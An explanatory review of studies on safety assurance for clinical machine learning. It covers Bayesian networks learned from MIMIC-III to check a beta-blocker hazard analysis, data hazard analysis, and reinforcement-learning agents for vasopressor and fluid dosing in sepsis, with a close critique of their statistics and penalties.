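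### How a Bayesian network gets its arrows

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows join variables, with a table of probabilities for each variable. If an arrow runs from A to B, then A is a parent of B, and B's table has a separate set of probabilities for each value of A. The arrows can't form a loop. To find the probability of any combination of values, one multiplies an entry from each table:

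P(x₁, …, x₆) = Π P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

Jia and colleagues chose this kind of model because it can distinguish direct from indirect associations. An invented example is an epidural that affects whether a patient gets the beta-blocker only by lowering blood pressure, with 60% of epidural patients having low blood pressure, compared with 20% of the others. The study estimates that, in one group of patients, nurses give the drug to 24% of those with low blood pressure and 45% of the rest. At those rates, 32% of epidural patients would get the drug, compared with 41% of the others. But among patients with low blood pressure, the share would be 24% with or without an epidural. The network therefore needs a link between epidural and blood pressure and another between blood pressure and the drug, but no direct link between epidural and drug.

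Jia and colleagues warn readers to interpret the arrows only as correlations. A diagram with an arrow reversed often fits the records equally well, because P(A) × P(B | A) equals P(B) × P(A | B).

Experts can draw the arrows by hand, as some engineers do in causal networks for automated driving. In structure learning, an algorithm chooses the arrows from data. Six variables allow 3,781,503 diagrams without loops, so the algorithm needs a way to score each diagram it considers and a way to search among them. Jia and colleagues used a greedy search, which typically changes one arrow at a time, keeps the change that raises the score most, and stops when no change raises it. This search can miss the best diagram if reaching it requires a change that lowers the score.

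Their score, known as BDeu, measures how probable the records are under a given diagram, averaged over all the values its probability tables could have. Each variable contributes

Πⱼ [ Γ(α/q) / Γ(α/q + Nⱼ) × Πₖ Γ(α/(rq) + Nⱼₖ) / Γ(α/(rq)) ]

and the contributions are multiplied together. Here r is the number of values the variable can take and q is the number of combinations of its parents' values. Nⱼ counts the patients with combination j, and Nⱼₖ counts those among them in whom the variable has value k. The function Γ extends the factorial, so Γ(n) = (n − 1)! for whole numbers.

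The remaining quantity, α, is the equivalent sample size, which the researcher must choose. It works like a number of imaginary patients spread evenly over all possible combinations before any real patients are counted. If α is small, the penalty for an extra arrow is larger, so an arrow is added only where the association is clear.

In a small invented example, the choice of α determines whether an epidural and the drug appear to be related. Of 20 patients with an epidural, 6 get the drug, and of 20 without one, 11 do. If α is 4, the diagram with no arrow between epidural and drug scores 1.13 times as high as the diagram with one. If α is 40, the diagram with the arrow scores 1.34 times as high as the one without.

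Jia and colleagues found their diagram "quite sensitive" to α. Larger values generally added arrows, and no accepted rule exists for choosing the value. They don't report the value they used or which arrows depended on it. With thousands of records, a strong association should produce an arrow at any reasonable α. But they could find only 141 epidural patients with a recorded time, so the epidural group may well be small, and its arrows are the most likely to depend on α.

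### The missing link between epidurals and low blood pressure

The experts expected the epidural to lower blood pressure, which would then lead the nurse to withhold the beta-blocker. In the learned diagram, low blood pressure and the epidural each had a direct link to the beta-blocker after surgery, but there was no link between them.

Jia and colleagues noticed the missing arrow because they had written down the chain in advance. Someone who had only run the algorithm would probably have tried to interpret the arrows it produced, and could easily have overlooked the missing one. This is the best example in their study of how a hazard analysis can help with reading a learned model.

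They first suspected confounding by vasopressors, since these drugs can keep a patient's blood pressure reading normal when it would otherwise be low. They reclassified patients taking them as having low blood pressure, but the diagram stayed the same. They then considered that an epidural may lower blood pressure only slightly, that the effect depends on how staff give the painkiller, and that many patients recover quickly, so a single reading the next morning could miss the drop.

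Another possibility was that nurses were withholding the beta-blocker from patients with epidurals as a precaution, even when their blood pressure was normal. This would explain the direct link between epidural and drug. Such a habit appeared in no guideline, so it would be the kind of difference between imagined and real work that the researchers had designed their method to find.

To investigate, Jia and colleagues used process mining on the 141 epidural patients with a recorded time. The software put each patient's events in order and counted how often one event came directly after another. Low blood pressure came directly after the epidural 88 times. They concluded that epidurals can cause low blood pressure, as doctors would expect, and that the link was probably missing because of the single morning reading.

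The process map also seemed to rule out the nurses' habit as the explanation. Of the 141 patients, 41 had chest surgery and one had a beta-blocker beforehand, but no patient had both. Under the minimum rule, none of them needed a beta-blocker after surgery, and only eight got one. The researchers inferred that most epidural patients didn't get the drug because they didn't need it.

That explains the direct link well, but it doesn't show that nurses lack the habit. If none of these patients needed the drug, their records can't show what nurses do when a patient with an epidural does need it. Jia and colleagues recommend collecting more data on patients who have an epidural, chest surgery and an earlier beta-blocker, which is the right way to test this.

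Only one patient in 141 was recorded as having taken a beta-blocker before surgery, which is also odd for such a common drug. The variable includes only doses given in hospital, and the researchers had no history of earlier medication. A patient who had taken a beta-blocker at home for years and arrived on the morning of the operation could therefore be recorded as never having taken one. Some of the 41 chest patients may have needed the drug after all.

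Jia and colleagues point out that process mining also can't display omitted doses, because a dose that nobody gives produces no event or time stamp. They were studying an omission, so they needed the Bayesian network, where "no beta-blocker" is a value like any other.

### Should epidurals stay on the list?

The researchers then revised their safety case. Its top claim is that the hospital controls the risk of atrial fibrillation. The part on missed doses depends on four smaller claims, about low blood pressure, the wrong form of the drug, understaffing and failed devices. The researchers kept low blood pressure as a cause of missed doses but removed the epidural as a cause of low blood pressure.

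This fits poorly with the 88 patients out of 141 (62%) whose blood pressure was low after an epidural. The two findings may be compatible, because the nurse goes by the blood pressure when the dose is due, and an epidural won't make the patient miss a dose if the drop has passed by morning. But the missing link in the diagram depends on one reading, and the process map contains no patient who needed the drug, so neither can show that epidurals are harmless for the patients the safety case is about.

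The 88 cases don't prove that epidurals caused the low blood pressure either. Jia and colleagues don't report how often blood pressure fell in similar patients without an epidural, and an operation can lower it in other ways, such as through blood loss. In a hazard analysis, that uncertainty is a reason to keep the epidural on the list of causes. Keeping it may lead staff to make some unnecessary checks, but removing it could mean that nobody plans for a real cause. The remaining claim about low blood pressure would cover part of the danger, but staff who know that an epidural is responsible may be able to adjust the painkiller instead of withholding the heart drug.

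Yan Jia, the lead researcher, developed the method further in a doctoral thesis, *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare* (2021). The thesis observes that engineers often get no feedback on a safety analysis unless an accident happens, and proposes learning from routine records to provide it. The chapter on beta-blockers does not repeat the earlier paper's process mining. It treats both the single reading and the nurses' habit as possible explanations, and suggests asking clinicians focused questions or watching them work. Talking to ward staff could settle more than another algorithm would. But the thesis still removes the epidural from the safety case, on less evidence than the earlier paper gave.

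Jia also warns that the results may not hold in other hospitals, even for the same kind of care. Even within the study, a mismatch between the analysis and the data may partly reflect differences between hospitals, because the team's clinician works in Bradford and the records come from Boston.

### What the estimates can support

Jia and colleagues then used 80% of the encounters to fill in the diagram's probability tables. They tested the resulting network on the remaining 20% by predicting atrial fibrillation from the other five variables. The network was right 72% of the time, with a sensitivity of 6% and a specificity of 98%. The corresponding figures for logistic regression were 70%, 5% and 96%. The researchers describe the network as slightly more accurate.

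These figures also reveal how common the diagnosis was. If p is the share of test patients who had it, then accuracy is p times the sensitivity plus (1 − p) times the specificity:

0.72 = 0.06p + 0.98(1 − p)

0.92p = 0.98 − 0.72 = 0.26

p ≈ 0.28

Always predicting "no" would be right for the remaining 72%, matching the network's accuracy and slightly exceeding that of logistic regression. In a test set of about 1,440 encounters, roughly 407 had the diagnosis. The network identified about 24 of them and raised about 21 false alarms.

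The network's risk estimates could still be informative. If it flags patients only when their estimated risk is above 50%, a common default, it will flag very few people even if its estimates are accurate. An AUC would have shown whether it estimated higher risks for the patients who had the diagnosis, but Jia and colleagues don't report one, and the test they do report gives no reason to trust the network's other estimates.

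The most striking of those estimates is for patients who definitely had chest surgery and had taken a beta-blocker beforehand. According to the network, 60% of them have atrial fibrillation if they get no beta-blocker afterwards, and 49% if they get one. Jia and colleagues call this an 11% absolute risk reduction and give a "number needed to treat" of 9 (1 divided by 0.11), meaning that doctors would have to treat nine patients to prevent one case. They say the result confirms that continuing the drug is beneficial.

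All of this is causal language, but the researchers had warned that their network shows only correlations. The patients who got the drug probably differed from those who did not. The study found that nurses give it less often when blood pressure is low, and patients with low blood pressure may be sicker and more prone to atrial fibrillation anyway. Suppose that 30% of the group had low blood pressure and that their risk of atrial fibrillation was 20 points higher for reasons unrelated to the drug. Low blood pressure would then affect 37% of the patients without the drug and 19% of those with it. That alone would create a gap in risk of almost 4 points. Age and severity of illness could add to this gap, and neither is among the six variables.

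A bias in the other direction could also make the drug look less helpful than it is. Doctors use beta-blockers to treat atrial fibrillation as well as to prevent it, so some patients may have received the drug because their heart rhythm had already changed. The true effect could therefore be larger or smaller than 11 points, and a randomized trial would measure it much better.

The precision of the estimate is also unclear, because the researchers don't give the number of patients in this group. In a simple comparison of 200 patients, with 40% receiving the drug, the margin of error would be about 14 points either way, which is larger than the difference itself. With 1,000 patients, it would be about 6 points.

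A more basic problem is that the outcome variable may cover more than atrial fibrillation. The researchers write that they counted every code beginning with 427 in ICD-9-CM, a system that American hospitals used for billing. *2015 ICD-9-CM Diagnosis Code 427* gives the category's title as "Cardiac dysrhythmias", and the list in *ICD-9-CM (ICD-9, ICD9, ICD9CM) Diagnosis Codes* includes atrial flutter, ventricular fibrillation, extra heartbeats and cardiac arrest under it. If the researchers counted all of these codes, their outcome was a wide range of rhythm disorders. Beta-blockers may affect these differently, so the 11 points can't be read as an effect on atrial fibrillation alone.

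Atrial fibrillation has its own code, 427.31, and using it would have fixed this problem. But Jia and colleagues admit that some patients may have had the condition before surgery, in which case no drug given afterward could have prevented it. *2015 ICD-9-CM Diagnosis Code 427.31* shows that the code covers both established atrial fibrillation and the kind that comes and goes, so it can't separate old cases from new ones. Doctors often prescribe beta-blockers for existing rhythm disorders, so old cases are probably common among patients who took the drug before surgery. This may be why the network's estimates for that group, 49% and 60%, are so far above the 28% in the test set as a whole.

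The estimates for low blood pressure are easier to accept. In the same group of patients, the network's estimated chance of getting the drug after surgery was 45% without low blood pressure and 24% with it. The experts had predicted this difference and had a good explanation for it. Jia and colleagues suggest that hospitals may need stronger controls at this point, but MIMIC-III has no data on controls, and some of the nurses were presumably right to withhold the drug.

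They say less about patients without low blood pressure. Of those who had been taking a beta-blocker, 55% got none in the first 24 hours. If 30% of the whole group had low blood pressure, about 61% of the group missed the drug, and 55% still would have if low blood pressure had made no difference. Low blood pressure, the confirmed cause, would then account for only about a tenth of the omissions. The rest must have other explanations, such as understaffing, prescriptions in the wrong form, a decision to restart the drug later, or gaps in the records.

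For this reason, the thesis's conclusion that most of the predicted causes arise in practice is too strong. The records covered low blood pressure and epidurals, which both belong to the first of five causes for one of the five hazards. Jia confirmed one of the two and rejected the other.

### Hazard analysis of the data set

Most of these problems lie in the data, not in the clinical care that the experts analysed. The researchers used SHARD to carefully list ways a nurse might fail to give a drug, but nobody made a similar list of ways a database might fail to record it. Several groups have proposed making one.

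In an article in the Journal of System Safety's *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (2023), Carter, Chan and colleagues, who mostly work for the US Army's aviation and missile centre, propose a "data hazard analysis" for aircraft software. People who check data sets usually count how often each attribute appears. Under the proposal, they would also consider what harm could follow if an attribute were missing or wrong. One way to do this is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers consider how each part of a system could fail and trace the effects upwards. Carter and colleagues cite CV-HAZOP as a model. It is a list of 1,469 entries on what can go wrong with the images given to computer vision systems.

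In the article's procedure, engineers do this before choosing or collecting any data, so that the most safety-critical attributes come first. If gaps remain, they could generate artificial data or add a safety requirement elsewhere in the system, and they would have to tell the certification authority about any gap they couldn't close. The article reports no trial of the procedure. Hospital researchers usually can't follow this order because they work with records that staff collected for other purposes. For them, the analysis can only show which questions a data set is unsuitable for answering.

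The self-driving truck company Torc has adapted the same technique to machine learning. Its *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025) points out that safety standards already require something similar. ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard, requires developers to look for weaknesses in machine learning data and to analyse the training process.

In *The Impact of Training Data Shortfalls on Safety*, Ryan Conmy, Ozturk and colleagues (2023) tried the idea on real patient records. Their model predicts whether a person with type 2 diabetes is at high risk of high blood pressure, which can lead to a heart attack or stroke if untreated. The researchers applied HAZOP guidewords to the training data, concentrating on body mass index (BMI), which the model relied on most. The table lists some of their results alongside problems that the same guidewords could have exposed in the beta-blocker data.

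| Guideword | Diabetes data | Beta-blocker data |
|---|---|---|
| No | Patients from an ethnic group are missing | Drugs taken at home are missing |
| Part of | Many visits have no BMI | Some epidurals have no recorded time |
| Before | The BMI is out of date by the time of diagnosis | The rhythm disorder may predate the operation |
| Late | The records come from late in the illness, when they no longer help to predict it | The blood pressure reading may come after the dose it should explain |
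| As well as | No interpretation | The outcome includes other rhythm disorders |

The right-hand column is easier to fill in once the problems are known, and a team working in advance might have missed some of them. But the guidewords would at least have prompted someone to ask what else a code beginning with 427 covers, and that person could have looked up the answer in a code book.

For each problem, Ryan Conmy and colleagues also looked for ways to reduce the risk, such as having an expert review the database, choosing training examples from across the whole range of BMI, and showing the doctor similar past patients. Some would be hard to carry out. The database is too large to review by hand, and showing a doctor past patients could breach those patients' confidentiality.

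Most variables were missing from more than half of the records, so the researchers used a second learning method to fill the gaps. Their clinical expert pointed out that a missing value can itself be a warning sign, for example if a patient was too ill with something else to attend the clinic. Replacing it with an estimate removes that sign from the data the model learns from.

The size of the data set also forced the researchers to reverse the order Jia and colleagues recommend, so that the learning guided the hazard analysis. The records contained over 14,000 variables for some 42,000 visits, far too many to examine one by one with guidewords. The researchers first reduced these to 20 variables that were common and related to diabetes, then trained a model and used its ranking of the variables to decide where to apply the hazard analysis. The analysts therefore never examined the variables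 removed in the first step. Ryan Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that training on a much larger set might reveal a cause of high blood pressure that nobody had considered.

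## Drug dosing for sepsis by reinforcement learning

In two studies of sepsis, researchers from the University of York and Imperial College London used lists of hazards to change a model that learns to recommend drug doses. In the beta-blocker study, by contrast, researchers used a learned model to check a hazard analysis.

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Blood pressure often drops, and doctors first try to raise it with intravenous fluid. If fluid isn't enough, the patient is in septic shock and needs a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Habli, Lawton and Porter report in *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020) that more than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital. Doctors traditionally aimed for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg and gave at least 30 mL of fluid per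 kilogram before starting a vasopressor. Many now doubt that one target suits everyone, and they disagree about how to balance the two treatments. If pressure is too low, the organs don't get enough blood, but excess fluid builds up in the body, and excessive pressure can cause bleeding or a stroke.

### How a program learns doses from past patients

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns to choose actions that maximise a numerical reward over time. The state is the information the agent has at one moment, here about 48 measurements such as blood pressure, age and laboratory results. The action is the dose it recommends for the next four hours. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

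Two influential sepsis agents came from overlapping research teams. One is the deep learning model that Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017), and the other is the AI Clinician, which an Imperial College team published in 2018. Both choose among 25 actions, made by combining five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. In the York version of the 2017 model, the vasopressor levels are as follows, in micrograms of norepinephrine (or the equivalent) per kilogram of body weight per minute (mcg/kg/min):

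| Level | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.002–0.079 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.08–0.2 | 0.135 |
| 3 | 0.201–0.449 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.45–1.005 | 0.786 |

Doctors usually consider a dose above 0.5 high, and they rarely go above 1.0.

The York version earns 15 points if the patient is alive after 90 days and loses 15 if not. It also gets small rewards along the way, based on a score of organ failure called SOFA and on lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when organs get too little oxygen. A dose can help now and do harm later, so the agent estimates a Q-value for each action, which is the total reward it can expect after taking that action in that state:

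Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here s is the state, a is the action, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. The agent recommends the action with the highest Q-value.

The agent learns these values by comparing each estimate with what happened one step later. Suppose it values a low dose at 9 points for a certain patient. The records show that the patient's organ failure eased over the next four hours, which earned 0.5 points, and the agent values the best action in the patient's new state at 10. If γ is 0.99, the target is 0.5 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.4, so training moves the estimate from 9 towards 10.4. Over many such corrections, information about survival spreads backwards from the end of each hospital stay to the earlier doses.

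An agent can't try bad doses on patients the way a chess program can try bad moves, so these agents learned from MIMIC-III, a set of patient records in which Boston doctors had already chosen every dose.

### A penalty for sudden jumps

Habli and colleagues noticed that the AI Clinician bases each recommendation only on the patient's current state. It could therefore recommend no vasopressor in one window and a very high dose in the next, whereas doctors normally change the dose gradually. Half of a dose of the vasopressor norepinephrine leaves the body within seconds or minutes, so such a change acts quickly. A sharp drop in the dose can make blood pressure collapse, and a sharp rise can cause dangerously high pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm.

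Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, centred a formal analysis on this hazard. They imagined a ward where a doctor writes down a dose, sees the agent's recommendation, and then makes the final decision. Two safety engineers, two machine learning engineers and an intensive care consultant applied the SHARD guidewords to this process. They found six hazards in giving vasopressors, including a late dose, the wrong drug and a sudden change between consecutive doses. They left out the guideword "early" because researchers are still studying whether earlier vasopressors help.

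The team listed 19 possible causes of a sudden change. Six arise at the bedside, such as a kink in the line, and three in the doctor's decision, such as trusting the agent too readily. Five concern faulty input data, for instance test results from another patient. The remaining five lie in the agent's design, and from them the team derived requirements R1 to R5, which support an overall requirement, R0:

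| Requirement | Content |
|---|---|
| R0 | Sudden changes in the recommended dose are close to clinicians' practice |
| R1 | The inputs contain enough information to control sudden changes |
| R2 | The reward reflects the desired clinical outcome |
| R3 | The training objective penalises hazardous behaviour |
| R4 | The developers tune the training settings on separate validation data |
| R5 | The developers select patients by recognised criteria for sepsis |

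These requirements are vague. Jia and colleagues report that their first model, a close copy of the 2017 one, satisfied R1 to R5 but badly failed R0, so measuring the hazard directly revealed a problem that checking the five supporting requirements had missed. The model recommended at least one dose jump of more than 0.75 mcg/kg/min for 756 of the 2,160 test patients, while their doctors made such a jump for only 60.

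The researchers then made two changes. They added an input, the change in dose relative to the previous step, and they added a penalty to the training objective:

L(θ) = E[(target − Q(s, a; θ))²] + λ₁ max(|Q(s, a; θ)| − 20, 0) + λ₂ max(|V| − 0.75, 0)

Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, θ, to make L as small as possible. The first term is the squared difference between the current estimate and the value estimated from the next step. The second term penalizes Q-values above 20 or below −20, and was already in the 2017 model. The third term is new and uses V, the recommended vasopressor dose minus the dose in the previous step. It is zero unless the dose jumps by more than 0.75. λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the two penalties.

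The results below come from this study and a conference paper on the same models, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020).

| Policy | Patients with a jump above 0.75 | Share of the time on a vasopressor | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 (3%) | 15% | 7.16 |
| Original agent | 756 (35%) | 38% | 10.9 |
| Modified agent | 170 (8%) | 24% | 8.07 |

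The modified agent produced jumps in 77.5% fewer patients than the original. The conference paper had already described the problem, both changes and the improvement a year before the full hazard analysis appeared. It's therefore unclear whether the team found the hazard by using the guidewords or already knew of it and fitted it into the table. The analysis did list 18 other causes, most of which could not be removed by changing the agent.

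### What the penalty can and can't explain

Jia and colleagues conclude that the modified agent meets R0, but its 8% rate is 2.8 times the clinicians' rate, and they did not say in advance how close the two had to be. However, an agent that uses vasopressors more often has more chances to jump. If we divide each rate by the share of time on the drug, the ratio falls to about 1.8. Part of the modified agent's improvement over the original may likewise come from recommending the drug less often.

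The threshold misses some large dose changes. Jia and colleagues measured each change between the medians of two dose levels, so going from level 0 to level 4 (0.786) counts as a jump but going from level 1 to level 4 (0.746) doesn't, although the danger to the patient is almost the same. An agent could therefore avoid the penalty by recommending a tiny dose for one step before the highest dose. They don't report how often the modified agent did this, though in the conference paper they describe its recommendations as much smoother overall. A threshold of 0.7 would have counted the change from level 1 to level 4 as a jump.

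The four-hour step can also hide gradual dose changes. Nurses adjust norepinephrine at the bedside, so a patient who had none in one window and a high dose in the next may have received many small increases in between. Some of the 60 jumps under clinicians may therefore have been gradual. Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, note that most studies in this field use four-hour steps despite concerns that these misrepresent how patients change. They compare steps of one, two, four and eight hours.

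Jia and colleagues also don't report a model with only one of the two changes, so it's impossible to tell which one helped. This matters because the penalty, as printed, shouldn't work. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, in which a program calculates how a tiny change in each internal number would affect L, then adjusts the numbers to lower L. But the recommended dose is the one with the highest Q-value (the argmax), and tiny changes in Q-values usually don't change which dose that is.

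Suppose a patient is on no vasopressor, and the agent values level 4 at 9.0 and level 0 at 8.5. It recommends level 4, so the penalty is λ₂ × (0.786 − 0.75) = 0.036λ₂. If training lowers the value of level 4 to 8.99, neither the recommendation nor the penalty changes. The penalty disappears only when the value of level 4 falls below 8.5. Until then the penalty's gradient is zero, so it doesn't cause gradient descent to lower that value.

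The conference paper prints the same formula, but the text of both papers describes the term as penalising the Q-values themselves. If the program did that, for example by lowering the Q-value of any action that caused a jump, the penalty would give training a useful signal. The code would show which version was used. If it follows the printed formula, the improvement must have come from the new input or from random differences between training runs, and the safety case wrongly attributes it to a control that had no effect. Moving the penalty into the reward would avoid the problem, because the agent learns from rewards without needing their gradient.

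The safety case also relies on an explanation of the model. Jia and colleagues trained random forests to imitate the agent and the clinicians, then ranked the inputs by importance. The organ failure score ranked highest for both, which the researchers found reassuring. But the forests predicted only whether a patient would get any vasopressor, so they can't be used to explain why the dose jumps.

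### The price of fewer jumps

The conference paper estimated each policy's expected reward using a model, built from the records, of how patients move between states. The original agent's estimated advantage over clinicians was 3.74 points, and the modified agent's was 0.91, about a quarter as large. By these estimates, the modification removed most of the benefit, although the 2021 paper presents the method as a way to reduce risk "without compromising its potential benefit".

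That may be a good trade, since the lost benefit may never have existed. Researchers can't directly test what would have happened to patients under doses they didn't receive. As further evidence, the conference paper reports that mortality was lowest among patients whose real dose matched the recommendation. But this was true of both the original and the modified agent, even though they disagree a great deal. Patients who need no vasopressor are usually less ill, and any sensible agent will agree with their doctors not to give one. Even an agent that never recommended a vasopressor would probably show the same pattern.

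### Four kinds of dangerous dose

The AI Clinician's own developers took a different approach, working with safety engineers from York. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS, York's safety method for learned components. According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), Yan Jia had pointed out that no fixed rule stopped the AI Clinician from making obviously dangerous decisions. The clinicians on the team therefore defined four scenarios in which a patient gets far too little or far too much of a treatment. In the table, "pressure" means mean arterial pressure. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid the patient has.

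| Scenario | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Clinicians' unsafe decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| B | Pressure above 95 | The maximum vasopressor dose, above 0.65 mcg/kg/min | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| C | Pressure of 55 or less and central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
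| D | Pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, and over 10 litres of surplus fluid | The maximum fluid rate, above 240 mL an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

The researchers counted unsafe decisions by clinicians and by the AI Clinician at the same points in the records. They then retrained the agent with an extra penalty of 30 points whenever a recorded decision matched one of the scenarios. They found by trial and error that a penalty of this size was needed to change the agent's behaviour.

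Across 984,269 data points, clinicians made 21,489 unsafe decisions. (The table's counts add up to exactly 1,000 more, presumably because some decisions fit two scenarios.) The original AI Clinician made 20,079 and the retrained one made 18,929, 12% fewer than the clinicians. The original agent did significantly better than clinicians in every scenario except C, where the difference could have been due to chance. The significance test treats all decisions as independent, but one patient can contribute many decisions and the agent and clinicians faced the same cases, so the p-values are hard to interpret.

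Retraining removed only 1,150 of the original agent's unsafe decisions, less than 6%. The agent's design may be one reason. The 2018 AI Clinician sorted patients into 750 groups and gave everyone in a group the same recommendation. If the retrained version did the same, a group could contain patients with pressures on both sides of 55, and no penalty could make the agent treat them differently. The comparison may also reflect a change of learning algorithm as well as the added penalty, since the 2018 agent used policy iteration and the retrained one used Q-learning.

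A penalty makes the program less likely to choose an unsafe action but doesn't rule it out. If the clinicians were certain that these decisions are always wrong, they could have the program block them, and the number of such decisions would fall to zero. The University of York's article calls the scenarios "unquestionably dangerous" and compares them to a self-driving car reversing into a wall, but there is reason in the records to be less certain.

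### Why half of the doctors' decisions looked unsafe

In scenario A, clinicians gave almost no treatment in more than half of the cases where blood pressure was below 55. Either intensive care doctors in Boston routinely neglected severely low blood pressure, or the scenario includes many patients for whom doing little was reasonable.

Festor and colleagues trained another model to predict when clinicians would make an unsafe decision. In scenario A, these decisions were more common in patients with less organ failure, lower lactate and no sedation. The researchers suggest that doctors may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. There's also no agreed threshold for low blood pressure. A faulty reading or a brief dip could also put a patient in scenario A, though the researchers don't discuss this.

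Other patients may have been dying. The researchers tried to exclude anyone whose doctors had stopped active treatment, but they acknowledge that some remained. Leaving low blood pressure untreated can be the right decision near the end of life. Including these patients makes clinicians look more dangerous and misleads the agent, which learns that patients who got little treatment died. In scenario B, a doctor may keep blood pressure high to protect the brain after certain kinds of bleeding.

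Staff were sometimes busy, so real neglect is also possible. But Festor and colleagues didn't compare the outcomes of safe and unsafe decisions, because past records make that comparison unreliable. "Unsafe" means that a decision matched the experts' description, and nobody has shown that it harmed the patient. Scenario A accounts for about 70% of the clinicians' unsafe decisions, so any doubt about it affects the whole comparison. The retrained agent recommends more low doses of vasopressor, which may correct untreated low blood pressure. If many of those patients were fine without the drug, the penalty taught the agent to overtreat them.

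Reviewing the full notes of a few hundred scenario A cases would help intensive care doctors narrow the definition, for example by requiring high lactate or two consecutive low readings.

### Did safety cost performance?

Festor and colleagues estimated the value of the original policy at 99.5 and that of the retrained one at 90, compared with 0 for the clinicians. They conclude that the familiar trade-off between safety and performance is "not really apparent here".

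These numbers can't support that conclusion. The retrained policy loses points for unsafe decisions and the original doesn't, so its value would fall even if the same number of patients survived. The researchers point this out. A fair comparison would score both policies on survival alone.

The estimated values also don't look like forecasts of survival, though they may follow some other scale. The 2018 design gave 100 points for survival and −100 for death. If those rewards still apply, and we ignore discounting, a value of 99.5 means that 99.75% of patients survive, and a value of 0 means that half die. Habli and colleagues put the 90-day mortality of these patients at about 20%, which would give the clinicians a value near 60.

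### Opposite verdicts on similar agents

The York study found that an agent trained on MIMIC-III chose dangerous jumps in dose for 12 times as many patients as clinicians did. The Imperial study found that another agent trained on the same database was slightly safer than clinicians. Jia and Ibrahim Habli worked on both studies.

The models differed, but the difference between the lists of hazards may matter more. None of the four scenarios involves the hazard that the jump penalty covers, a sudden change in dose, so an agent could pass either test and fail the other. The fixes could also conflict. An agent that learns to treat severe low pressure promptly may jump from no vasopressor to a high dose, while one that learns to avoid jumps may treat it too slowly. Nobody has reported running both tests on one agent.

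The studies also use doctors' decisions differently. Jia and colleagues treat them as a standard for the agent to approach, while Festor and colleagues treat them as a benchmark for it to beat. Doctors' habits are a reasonable guide when a danger is well known, such as changing a vasopressor dose too fast, but an agent that only copied them could never improve on them.

Both teams say their agents aren't ready for patients. Researchers have since used a simulated intensive care ward to study whether doctors would notice and reject a dangerous recommendation.

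### Why past records mislead an agent

Both studies involve learning a treatment policy from other people's decisions. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes the basic difficulty, which is that records contain outcomes only for the treatments patients received. An agent that imitates doctors stays close to this evidence but ignores whether patients did well, while one that maximises reward can drift towards treatments that can't be checked against the records.

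Rare treatments are a particular danger. Suppose only three patients in a certain state got the highest dose and all three survived. If the true survival rate is 70%, this will happen by luck about a third of the time. The agent may then value the dose as if everyone survives it, and because it always picks the highest Q-value, it favours actions whose values are too high. For doses that no patient received, the estimate can be almost anything. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) calls this a "subtle but dangerous failure mode". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent would try the action, see the bad result and correct itself, but an agent that learns from fixed records can't do this. This may be why the original York agent jumped so often, since the doctors in its records had rarely made such jumps.

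Confounding adds to the problem. Doctors give more vasopressor to sicker patients, so the drug can look harmful. The agent can adjust for how ill a patient is only as far as its inputs describe the illness. For example, a doctor can see that a patient is waterlogged, but the electronic record misses some fluid losses. Habli and colleagues warn that an agent could therefore recommend still more fluid.

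### The vasopressin study

Vasopressin is a second vasopressor that doctors may add when norepinephrine isn't enough, and they disagree about when to start it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used data from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals to train an agent that decided each hour only whether to start the drug. They then compared its rule with the treatment that 10,217 patients received at 227 other hospitals.

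The agent would have given vasopressin to 87% of these patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. It would also have started vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose, 0.20 instead of 0.37 mcg/kg/min. After adjusting for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' decisions agreed with the agent's (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

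This is better evidence than either dosing study offers, because it comes from many hospitals and tests survival directly. It's still observational. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an E-value, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the whole result. For a common outcome, the usual method first takes the square root of the inverted odds ratio:

R = √(1 / 0.81) ≈ 1.11

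E = R + √(R(R − 1)) ≈ 1.46

A hidden factor could therefore explain the result if it made both death and disagreement with the rule about 46% more likely. Making both about 27% more likely would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. The data don't show how soon patients got the right antibiotics or when doctors removed the source of infection, and delays in either could plausibly have an effect of this size.

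The result also depends on the settings. It was no longer significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or weighted the parts of the reward equally. When they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 and its confidence interval included 1, the value for no effect.

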